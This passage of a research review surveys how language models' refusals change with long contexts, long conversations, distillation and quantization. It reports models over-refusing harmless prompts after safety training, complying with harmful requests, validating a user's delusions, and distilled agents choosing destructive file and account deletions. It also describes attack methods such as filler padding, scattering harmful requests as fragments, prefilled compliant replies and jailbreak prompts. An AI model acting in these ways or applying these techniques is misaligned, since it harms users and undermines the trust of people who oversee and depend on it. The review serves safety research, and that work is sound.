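| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then rose near the model's limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest test |

The size of the drop in Grok's refusal rate is unclear. The paper's abstract gives the rate as about 10% with 200,000 tokens of filler, but the main text describes it as half its original level, which would be about 40%.

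GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may not mean it became safer, because the filler had also halved its score on harmless tasks. A model that can no longer follow its task may reply that it can't help, and an automated judge may count that as a refusal. That reply isn't evidence that the model detected any harm, and the same model might comply without the filler. With 800,000 tokens of filler, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate came back down while its performance kept falling, although the tasks were just as harmful as before.

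Measuring how often a model refuses harmless tasks with the same filler would help to distinguish confusion from caution. If a model refused 40% of harmful tasks and 35% of harmless ones, only the 5-point difference would suggest that it could tell them apart. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals, and they question whether refusal rates are a useful measure of safety here.

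Grok's lower refusal rate is also hard to interpret, because the model became less able to carry out harmful tasks. Its score on them dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok also kept more of their ability when the filler came before the task than when it came after, where an agent's tool outputs accumulate. GPT-4.1-nano did best when the filler was fiction and worst when it described other tasks. A real agent's history is more like a list of other tasks than a string of random tokens, so tests with random filler may understate how much a long working session confuses a model.

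### Harmful aims that a model has to infer

Padding leaves the harmful request intact. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) instead split 100 harmful requests from AdvBench into two to four fragments each and scattered the fragments through text from books, so that no single passage stated a request in full. Every prompt ended with the same neutral question, which asked the model to describe the complete procedure.

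In the simplest version, one fragment gives an action and another gives its target. In the hardest, the model must also infer an unstated idea that connects the fragments. As a control, the researchers inserted the original request without splitting it. The table shows the share of safe replies with no book text and with 64,000 tokens of it, averaged over the three ways of splitting a request.

| Model | Aim stated, no book text | Aim stated, 64,000 tokens | Aim inferred, no book text | Aim inferred, 64,000 tokens |
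|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 100% | 100% | 44% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 27% | 6% |
| Average of all 15 models | 100% | 95% | 55% | 42% |

When the model had to infer the aim, the average fell by 45 points without any book text, and adding the long text lowered it by another 13. Longer inputs make the problem worse, but most of the drop occurs even with a short prompt.

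The effect of length varied widely across models. Safe replies fell by 51 points in gpt-oss-120b and rose by 16 points in Qwen3-Next. Qwen's rise could be another effect of confusion, because Fu and colleagues counted a reply as safe unless it received the highest of five harmfulness scores. If a model failed to find the fragments, its reply would have counted as safe.

Confusion doesn't explain the unsafe replies, however. When the researchers split up harmless aims in the same way, gpt-oss-20b worked out at least 95% of them at every length. With 64,000 tokens and the hardest kind of puzzle, it worked out every harmless aim but replied safely to only 40% of the harmful ones.

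The model often seems to piece together a harmful request without identifying it as harmful. In self-jailbreaking, by contrast, a model identifies the harm and then reasons its way to complying. With low reasoning effort on inputs of 16,000 tokens, 72.7% of gpt-oss-20b's replies fulfilled the harmful aim without identifying it as harmful, and another 20.3% gave a warning but still complied. With high effort, these shares fell to 13.0% and 10.0%. For gpt-oss-120b at 64,000 tokens, raising the effort from low to high increased the share of safe replies from 12% to 63%.

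Additional safety training helped too, but it caused heavy over-refusal. Fu and colleagues compared DeepSeek's distilled 7B model with two versions that had received safety training designed for reasoning models:

| Model | Safe when the aim is stated | Safe when the aim is inferred | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| With SafePATH | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
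| With STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

Some of the improvement on inferred aims may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse, a common side effect of repairing safety. STAR-1 caused nearly as much over-refusal as SafePATH but less than half the improvement.

### Long conversations

In a long conversation, unlike a long document, the model has written about half of the text. Its earlier replies stay in the context window, and models tend to continue the patterns in it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might point a user to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards.

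*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured this kind of decline in three open models. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal, either medical advice that should come from a professional or information about building weapons.

| Reply | Range of safe-reply rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 85% to 100% | 96% |
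| 6th | 38% to 61% | 49% |
| 51st | 15% to 44% | 31% |

Most of the decline had happened by the sixth reply. The experiment doesn't isolate length, because the simulated user kept pushing and the conversation continued after the model first gave an unsafe answer, which then stayed in its context. Later in the conversations, the user's messages became less openly harmful while the model's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the history mattered as well as the latest message, although a user can request more of the same harmful material in an innocent-looking message.

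A better control would put the harmful request at the end of an equally long but harmless conversation. The results also depend on only two starting prompts and one automated judge.

A single follow-up can weaken a safe response. In *TAF-MED* (2026), simulated users said they intended to treat themselves and asked for medical guidance. Across 4,000 conversations, the share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. Among conversations that began safely, 79.9% became unsafe at the second turn when the user compared themselves with other people, but only 21.5% did when the user asked about obtaining a drug.

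Some models become safer as a conversation continues. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, tested five models with the same transcript, in which a researcher played a user who becomes convinced that reality is a simulation. The models answered 12 test prompts after reading none of the transcript, its first 50 turns, or all 116. Human raters scored each reply's risk from 0 to 3, based on behavior such as endorsing the delusion or advising the user to act on it.

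GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 without the transcript to 1.50 with part of it and 2.12 with all of it. As the transcript grew, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant instead challenged the delusion more and did more to direct the user to help. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 without the transcript, so a short test would have revealed its problem. But a short test would have underestimated the danger of GPT-4o and missed the improvement in the two safer models.

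The transcript becomes more delusional as it gets longer, so Nicholls and colleagues can't separate the effects of length and content either. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) separates them better by comparing matched conversations in which the user's distress escalates with or without delusional beliefs. Of the turns in which open models validated what the user said, 73% to 81% were unsafe in the delusional conversations, compared with 28% to 38% in the others. The number of turns alone probably doesn't explain this difference.

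Developers have started to train directly for long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that updates improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. It doesn't give the rates before or after the updates, so we can't tell how often the model still fails.

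Models may need similar training for long agent tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and training one model to remember them kept it aligned for longer.

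## Does a distilled model inherit its teacher's safety?

Developers usually distill a large teacher model into a smaller student to get much of the teacher's ability at lower cost. The student doesn't reliably inherit the teacher's safety, and students that could refuse before distillation often get worse at it.

### Learning from text and from probabilities

In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher writes replies to a set of prompts and the student learns to imitate them. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the teacher's reply and $q$ the student's probabilities, the loss is

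$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}=-\sum_{t}\log q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

This is ordinary SFT on text from another model. It works even when a company keeps its model's token probabilities private.

With access to the probabilities $p$ that the teacher gives to every possible next token, developers can train the student to match all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prob}}=\sum_{t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

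Suppose the teacher has a 70% chance of opening a reply with "Here" and a 30% chance of opening it with "Sorry". One written reply contains only one of those words. The teacher's probabilities include both, and a student trained to match them has a loss above zero until it also gives "Sorry" a 30% chance.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also uses on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the replies and the teacher supplies only the probabilities. The paper swaps $p$ and $q$ in the KL divergence.

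Distillation, like any other training, can make a student forget its earlier safety training. The student may also never learn the teacher's safety behavior, because most distillation prompts are harmless and the teacher answers them rather than refusing. This matters most when the student starts as a base model, because it hasn't already been trained to refuse.

### The chat template

A chat model normally receives its input in a chat template, a fixed format with special markers for where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested whether this format affects how much safety a student loses. They distilled three instruction-tuned students from larger models of the same families, using about 11,000 harmless examples from Dolly. The training loss weighted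 Dolly's answers and the teacher's probabilities equally. The researchers tested every student with its chat template.

| Student | Before distillation | Distilled without the template | Distilled with the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful compliance, SorryBench** | | | |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| **Harmful compliance, HarmBench** | | | |
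| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| **Usefulness score** | | | |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.4 | 23.6 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.8 | 24.8 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.5 | 24.0 | 29.0 |

Gemma's harmful compliance on SorryBench rose by 35.3 points with the template and 3.1 points without it, but the student also gained much less usefulness without the template. The usefulness score measures how much a reply's wording overlaps with a reference answer, so part of the usefulness gain may just reflect Dolly's style.

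The teacher probably wasn't the main cause of the loss of safety. When trained on the same data in the chat template without a teacher, Gemma complied with 53.2% of SorryBench's unsafe requests and Qwen with 41.7%. Both rates are slightly higher than with distillation, which points to forgetting of earlier safety training.

Distilling without the template also hides some of the damage, because the students lost refusals mainly in the format they trained in. Tested without the template, the Gemma student distilled this way complied with 41.0% of the SorryBench requests, up from 19.9% before distillation. Llama's rate rose from 35.2% to 50.6% and Qwen's from 44.9% to 57.7%. Anyone who runs an open model can leave out the template.

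Distillation changed the models' refusal direction much more when it used the template. Cosine similarity to the original direction fell to between 0.53 and 0.75, compared with at least 0.97 without the template. An even mix of the two formats was a poor compromise for Gemma, which gained nearly all the usefulness but whose harmful compliance still rose to 38.9%.

Budathoki and colleagues' results don't clearly support their conclusion that the student's template matters more than the teacher's. The Gemma student complied with 18.3% of SorryBench's unsafe requests when only it used the template and 16.9% when only the teacher did, both slightly lower than when neither used it. Compliance rose sharply only when both used it. An appendix also describes the teachers as fine-tuned, and fine-tuning the 9B Gemma teacher with the template raised its compliance from 12.1% to 46.4%. If the researchers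 distilled from that version, the student learned from a teacher that had already lost many of its refusals.

### Distilled reasoning models

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models from 13 families on five sets of harmful requests. The models DeepSeek distilled from R1 formed one of the three least safe families. The ranking uses each model's worst result when the researchers added text imitating the start of a compliant reasoning trace, so it is weak evidence of how the models respond to plain requests.

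In the most striking before-and-after comparison, which also added text to the end of each prompt, harmful compliance on AdvBench was 7.9% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 58.6% for DeepSeek's distilled 70B model. But this may not be a comparison with the distilled model's direct parent, which Kirichenko and colleagues give as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

Other distilled models resisted the added text better than the models they came from. One of these started from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which was not very safe to begin with. Li and colleagues conclude that distilling reasoning systematically weakens safety, but their evidence is mixed. The models' different starting points also make that evidence harder to interpret, as they do for Kini and colleagues' figures on distilled models.

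The study also tested hybrid models, which use the same weights to either answer directly (fast thinking) or write a reasoning trace first (slow thinking). The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests from SorryBench, including versions reworded to get around refusals.

| Model | Fast thinking | Slow thinking, answer only | Slow thinking, trace or answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
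| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Average | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.3% |

Li and colleagues count a response as harmful if either the reasoning trace or the answer is harmful, which makes sense if users can read the trace. By that measure, slow thinking raises the average rate of harmful responses by 7 points. The rise is only 1.5 points when answers alone are counted, because the models sometimes wrote harmful material in the trace and then refused. Even so, slow thinking made Qwen3-32B's answers harmful almost twice as often, while GLM-4.5-Air's answers became safer.

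The three safest models in the overall ranking were all reasoning models, so slow thinking isn't always the riskier mode. Li and colleagues report that the models distilled from R1 are less safe both with and without slow thinking, so skipping the reasoning trace probably wouldn't restore the lost refusals.

### Copying a teacher's refusals

If harmless prompts never show the teacher's refusals, an obvious remedy is to distill on harmful ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried this with about 28,000 safety-related prompts in ten languages. OpenAI's o1-mini wrote the replies, and three instruction-tuned students learned to imitate them. On a separate test, also in ten languages, o1-mini complied with only 3.1% of the harmful prompts. All three students ended up with higher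 rates than they started with:

| Student | Before | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's rise of 1.4 points was well within the noise. The rises of 16.6 points for Gemma and 2.6 points for Qwen persisted when the researchers repeated the training.

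Zhang and colleagues propose three causes that may reinforce each other. One is that many of o1-mini's replies weren't plain refusals. An automated judge classed 33.1% as "boundary" cases, such as careful answers about controversial history or unsafe role-play. A student could learn from these to engage with sensitive requests without learning where to stop. The researchers tested only this cause directly. Training on simple refusals alone left Llama and Qwen safer than at the start, though Gemma's rate still more than doubled.

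That result supports the explanation, but the smaller data set also meant less training, and the researchers ran no control that removed the same number of replies at random. They also didn't check whether the students trained on simple refusals had begun to refuse harmless requests.

Another proposed cause is that students amplify their teacher's flaws. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that distillation passes on a teacher's errors disproportionately, and that this effect grows as the student relies more on the teacher. Amplification is therefore plausible here, because the researchers used o1-mini's replies as they were. They could have tested this explanation by removing only the unsafe replies.

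The researchers consider forgetting the most important cause and cite a drop of 5 to 8 points in the students' scores on school mathematics. But the scores fell about as much after training on simple refusals, when Llama and Qwen became safer. The lower scores therefore don't show that a student has forgotten how to refuse.

### Choosing a better teacher

A safer teacher doesn't necessarily produce a safer student. When Pathmanathan and Huang distilled safety reasoning, larger teachers gave fewer harmful replies to the training prompts, but their students weren't consistently safer, even in some cases where teacher and student came from the same base model.

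The filtering may explain part of this. The researchers discarded harmful replies before training, so a less safe teacher mostly supplied fewer examples rather than worse ones. The students' unsafe replies also seemed to reflect their old behavior, which a better teacher can't directly change.

The choice of teacher did affect general ability. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct learned from a 1.5B teacher, its scores on knowledge and mathematics tests fell by 48% to 57%. A small teacher can therefore make its student much less capable even when the student refuses well.

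### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Harmless data can still pass some of a teacher's behavior to a student. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They then removed every reply that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often said cats.

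Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when the teacher and student shared a base model. A simplified calculation shows why that matters. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount $\Delta$, and let $J(x)$ describe how the model's outputs on prompt $x$ respond to changes in the weights. If the student takes one small step toward the teacher's outputs under a squared-error loss, its weights change by

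$$\delta=\eta\,J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\|J(x)\Delta\|^2\ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. A student with different starting weights has a different $J(x)$, so the guarantee disappears. Even with shared weights, the calculation doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer.

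Later experiments show that a shared starting point greatly helps traits pass from teacher to student but isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues trained small Pythia models on number sequences. Among students that favored the teacher's preferred animal more than any control did, the animal's probability rose by a median of 35.3 points if the teacher was the same model, but only 0.8 points if the teacher had different starting weights and saw its pretraining data in a different order. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), skill at counting letters passed between copies of a Qwen model through answers to ordinary instructions, but a student from the Nemotron family scored only 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the weaker transfer between different models to parts of the teacher's signal specific to one model.

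This condition matters less when the student learns from the teacher's token probabilities. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, preferences also passed between models of different sizes and families, and using the same model as teacher and student gave no consistent advantage. The training text didn't mention animals, but the teacher still assigned probabilities to animal words. Removing those words from the loss greatly reduced the transfer.

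Researchers also disagree about which training methods allow the effect. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for each setup and found that the smallest LoRA updates transferred the trait best. A student trained this way named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for one with all its weights trained on the same data. More data narrowed the gap, so the effect isn't limited to LoRA.

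Weakened refusals can also pass from teacher to student through harmless data. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened two teachers' refusals by shifting their activations along the refusal direction. They then trained unmodified copies of the same models on the teachers' answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts.

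| Model | Weakened teacher | Its student | Student of the normal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 60% | 6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 97% | 33% | 2% |

Relative to the control students, the Qwen student picked up 61% of its teacher's rise in harmful compliance and the Llama student 32%. At milder settings, the Llama students hardly changed even when their teacher complied with 45% of harmful requests. The harmless answers may have differed visibly, for instance by sounding more eager to help. The researchers didn't test a random direction as a control, or whether strong refusals can pass to a weaker student in the same way.

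The control students trained on harmless answers from their own original model, and their harmful compliance was only 1 or 2 points above that model's. This fits the idea that a model changes little when it trains on text it would have written itself.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, found a similar effect in agents. They trained a Llama teacher to delete files and accounts, had it plan harmless tasks, and discarded every plan that mentioned deletion. After training on the remaining plans, a student from the same Llama model chose a destructive action first on 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, up from 1.2%. Its rate varied from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs. A control student, whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format, chose a destructive action first on 6.9%. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher also became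 more destructive on average, rising from 16.2% to 25.5%, though it became less destructive in one of its three runs.

Checking the data more carefully didn't help. Dang and colleagues had another model review 1,200 of the filtered plans, and it removed just one. Students trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first 41.8% of the time.

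## Does quantization change what a model refuses?

Quantization makes a model cheaper to run by storing its weights less precisely, usually without further training, whereas distillation trains a smaller model. Some quantized models refuse much less often than the originals, while others refuse about as often or more. When there is no further training, the drop in refusals has no obvious cause, because the model has no new data to learn from.

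The number of bits only partly explains how quantization changes a model's refusals. Cutting weights to 2 bits often weakens refusals, but at 4 bits, a very common choice, the outcome depends on the particular build, which is the file that one program produces from one model.

### Rounding weights to 4 bits

Open models usually come with 16 bits per weight. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so a quantization program divides the weights into small groups, often of 64, and spreads 16 allowed values evenly between each group's smallest and largest weight. It then rounds every weight $w$ to the nearest allowed value:

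$$s=\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{15},\qquad \hat w=w_{\min}+s\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{w-w_{\min}}{s}\right).$$

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45. With 4 bits, the step $s$ is 0.05, so a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10 (an error of −0.02) and a weight of −0.07 becomes −0.05 (an error of +0.02). With 8 bits, there are 256 allowed values, and the largest possible error shrinks from 0.025 to about 0.0015. With 2 bits, there are only four allowed values, and 0.12 becomes 0.20. One unusually large weight widens the step for its whole group, so programs keep the groups small.

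GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ come up repeatedly in the studies. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Its builds range from Q8_0 (8 bits) through Q4_K_M (4 bits) to Q2_K (2 bits). AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that matter most to the model's output and rescales them before rounding so they lose less precision. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate for the errors.

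### Good text, fewer refusals

Developers often check that a quantized model still writes well and assume that it also refuses as reliably as before. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested this assumption on 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The main quality measure was BERTScore, which rates how closely a reply's meaning matches that of a reference text.

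In ten combinations, refusals fell by 11 to 68 points while text quality rose or fell by no more than about 2 points:

| Model | Format | Change in text quality | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
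| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | GGUF, Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the study's 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds are in this list. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B also refused less often, but their text got worse as well, so a quality check would have caught them.

A developer checking only for a drop in quality would approve all ten. But the 1B model's gains of more than 8 points are suspicious, because rounding shouldn't make a model write better. These builds probably reply differently from the original model.

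Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety across the formats of each model. For all 36 pairs of measures, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. This shows that quality isn't a dependable guide to safety, but not that the relationship truly reverses from one model to another, because six correlations with random signs would all have the same sign only about 3% of the time.

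The size of the losses depends on how one counts refusals. In Kadadekar's summary by format, the largest change measured by an automated judge is 51.4 points for GPTQ and 8.2 points for Q3_K_S, but the list above includes falls of 68.2 and 13.6 points in those formats. The judge's figure for Q3_K_S is below the study's own 10-point threshold. This is hard to reconcile with Kadadekar's report that relabeling by a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, changed none of the ten classifications.

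Under both counts, the format mattered more than the number of bits. By the judge's count, no GGUF build from Q8_0 down to Q4_K_M changed refusals by more than 3 points, and the largest change at 2 bits was 16 points. AWQ and GPTQ, both at 4 bits, each had a build that changed refusals by more than 50 points.

The builds that lost refusals also tended to word their remaining refusals less uniformly. A score based on four features of this wording flagged all ten risky builds and did not flag 23 others. But Kadadekar tuned the score on the same builds. Computing it also requires the model's replies to harmful requests, which a tester could grade directly instead.

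### Two shifts in opposite directions

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) asked whether a change in refusals comes from quantization itself or from any disturbance of the same size. Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting the data for them, but in a private repository rather than a public registry.

The study tested three models in two settings. With a forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests and had to continue a reply whose first eight tokens already complied. With a free start, it wrote the whole reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts. Kaya hadn't used these prompts in the exploratory tests. The table shows how many points compliance changed from the original model to the standard 4-bit build, as scored by an automated judge.

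| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only Qwen2.5-3B's rise of 6.2 points and Llama's fall of 10.3 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Kaya also labeled some of the forced-start replies by hand, without knowing which build had written them. By these labels, Qwen2.5-3B's rise was 19.4 points. This is larger than the judge's figure because the judge missed many replies that had begun to comply but then hit the study's limit of 128 tokens. The direction of the shift is well supported, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33 points. Kaya labeled all 101 pairs of replies on which the judge's two labels differed. In 34 of them only the 4-bit reply was harmful, and in 9 only the original's was, which contributes $(34-9)/562$, or 4.4 points,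 to the rise. The other 15 points come from a sample of 50 pairs, half of which each stand for about 16 prompts.

Llama's apparent improvement in safety, a fall from 45.0% to 34.8%, seems to come from refusing more prompts written in the style of a jailbreak rather than from recognizing harm better. The 4-bit build also refused 15.2% of harmless prompts written in that style, up from 9.5%, while it refused plain harmless requests about as often as before.

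### The pattern of the error and its size

Kaya first measured how much a model's replies vary without any important change to the model. The experiments always used the most likely next token, so rerunning the original model produced identical text. An 8-bit build has only tiny rounding errors, but most of its forced-start replies were still worded differently from the original's. Churn was 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% in the three models, while the compliance rate changed by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, which is within the range of chance.

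The 8-bit build therefore shows what a change with no real effect looks like. Many replies under a forced start are close to the boundary between complying and refusing, so a tiny difference in an early token can switch them in either direction. Churn roughly doubled at 4 bits.

The next step was to build models with artificial errors as large as the real ones. In the earlier example, rounding turned a weight of 0.12 into 0.10. Kaya's controls change that error in four ways:

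- **Shuffled:** the weight receives the error of another weight in its group.
- **Gaussian:** random noise of the same overall size replaces the rounding errors.
- **Reversed:** the error changes sign, so 0.12 becomes 0.14.
- **Scaled:** the error is half as large (0.11) or twice as large (0.08).

Kaya ran these controls in the two cases with a clear shift. The table gives the change in compliance in points.

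| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled, three versions | −1.8 to +2.7 | −7.3 to −1.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | −2.5 to +2.0 | +0.3 to +6.5 |
| Average of these six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Rounding errors made Qwen2.5-3B more compliant, but shuffled and Gaussian versions of the same size had almost no effect on average on either Qwen or Llama. The direction of each shift therefore depends on the specific pattern of rounding errors.

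The reversed and scaled versions support this, but they add less than they seem to. If $C(W)$ is the compliance rate of a model with weights $W$, and $E$ is a small error, then roughly

$$C(W+aE)\approx C(W)+a\,\nabla C(W)\cdot E.$$

The shift doubles when $a$ doubles and reverses when $a$ changes sign, whatever pattern $E$ has, so a random pattern that happened to change behavior would probably pass the same test. One of Llama's Gaussian versions raised compliance by 6.5 points, more than chance would explain. The controls link each shift to the errors in one build, but they don't show that quantization in general pushes models toward or away from refusing. Six random versions are also too few to show how unusual the real errors are.

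The increase may not be due to chance alone. Three other 4-bit or mostly 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-3B, including an AWQ build, also became more compliant, by 4 to 8 points. But a build in another 4-bit format, MXFP4, barely changed in compliance (−0.7 points), although it had lost more general ability by Kaya's measure than any of them.

That measure was the probability that a build gives to the original model's replies to harmless prompts. Llama's half-size error barely changed it, but compliance fell by 5.8 points. This supports Kadadekar's conclusion that an ordinary quality check can miss a change in refusals, using a different measure and a shift in the opposite direction.

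Inspecting a model's internals doesn't replace testing either. In Kaya's builds, the real errors moved activations along the refusal direction as expected, but so did some errors that left behavior unchanged. Kadadekar found that the refusal direction in every AWQ and GPTQ build had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the original, even in builds that had lost most of their refusals.

### Why the audits disagree

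Model size probably explains part of the difference between Kadadekar's large losses and Kaya's small, mixed shifts. Kadadekar's two largest losses were in a model with 1 billion parameters, while Kaya's models had 3 to 4 billion.

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) also found that quantization weakened a smaller model's refusals more. Simple 4-bit rounding raised harmful compliance from 14.7% to 19.0% in Qwen3-4B and from 56.7% to 77.6% in Qwen3-1.7B, though the test setups differed slightly. But 42% of the smaller model's replies were repetitive after rounding, up from 3%. In one example, the model was asked for an insult and kept repeating that it wasn't "insinuating" anyone. Some of the rise may therefore come from the judge misgrading incoherent replies as compliance.

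Size can't be the whole explanation, because Kadadekar and Kaya both tested Llama-3.2-3B with AWQ and GPTQ and got different results. Kadadekar found that refusals fell by about 20 points with each method. Kaya found no significant change in compliance with AWQ and a 5.2-point drop with GPTQ.

The two studies used different software to make their builds, which could matter a great deal. Kaya excluded the GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B because it was so damaged that it could no longer predict ordinary text. Kadadekar's ten builds had passed a quality check, so they can't have been that badly damaged, but the conversion could still have introduced a subtler fault. Nobody has run both sets of builds through the same test.

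The prompts and scoring also differed. Kaya's comparison of AWQ and GPTQ on this model used only jailbreak prompts, which the original model already complied with 45% of the time, while Kadadekar's tests included plain harmful requests. Kadadekar counted refusals, while Kaya's judge checked whether the reply contained what the user asked for. A vague or garbled reply therefore lowers Kadadekar's refusal count without raising Kaya's compliance count.

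The studies agree on Q4_K_M. Scores from Kadadekar's judge changed by less than 3 points in all six models, and Kaya found no significant shift in either of the two models tested. These results don't guarantee that another Q4_K_M build will be safe, and one of Kadadekar's six models failed the full set of checks.

Earlier audits were just as mixed. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, gave two models 1,067 risky questions and measured the share of safe replies:

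| 4-bit method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (full precision) | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK, which leaves the most important weights unrounded, was the safest method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. These results come from an automated judge whose labels matched those of five human experts on 92% of replies. The experts labeled 13.5% of replies from a 2-bit QUIP# build of Llama unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the original. They labeled another 6.3% of the 2-bit build's replies as gibberish or repetition.

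According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), Hong and colleagues (2024) found that 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or improves a model's trustworthiness. Kaya cites two studies that may partly explain why results vary. Wu and colleagues (2026) found that quantization narrows the margins by which models make decisions, and Razan and Shivam (2026) found that a model's weakest refusals were the ones that broke. If so, a test of borderline requests would show far more change than a test of blatant ones.

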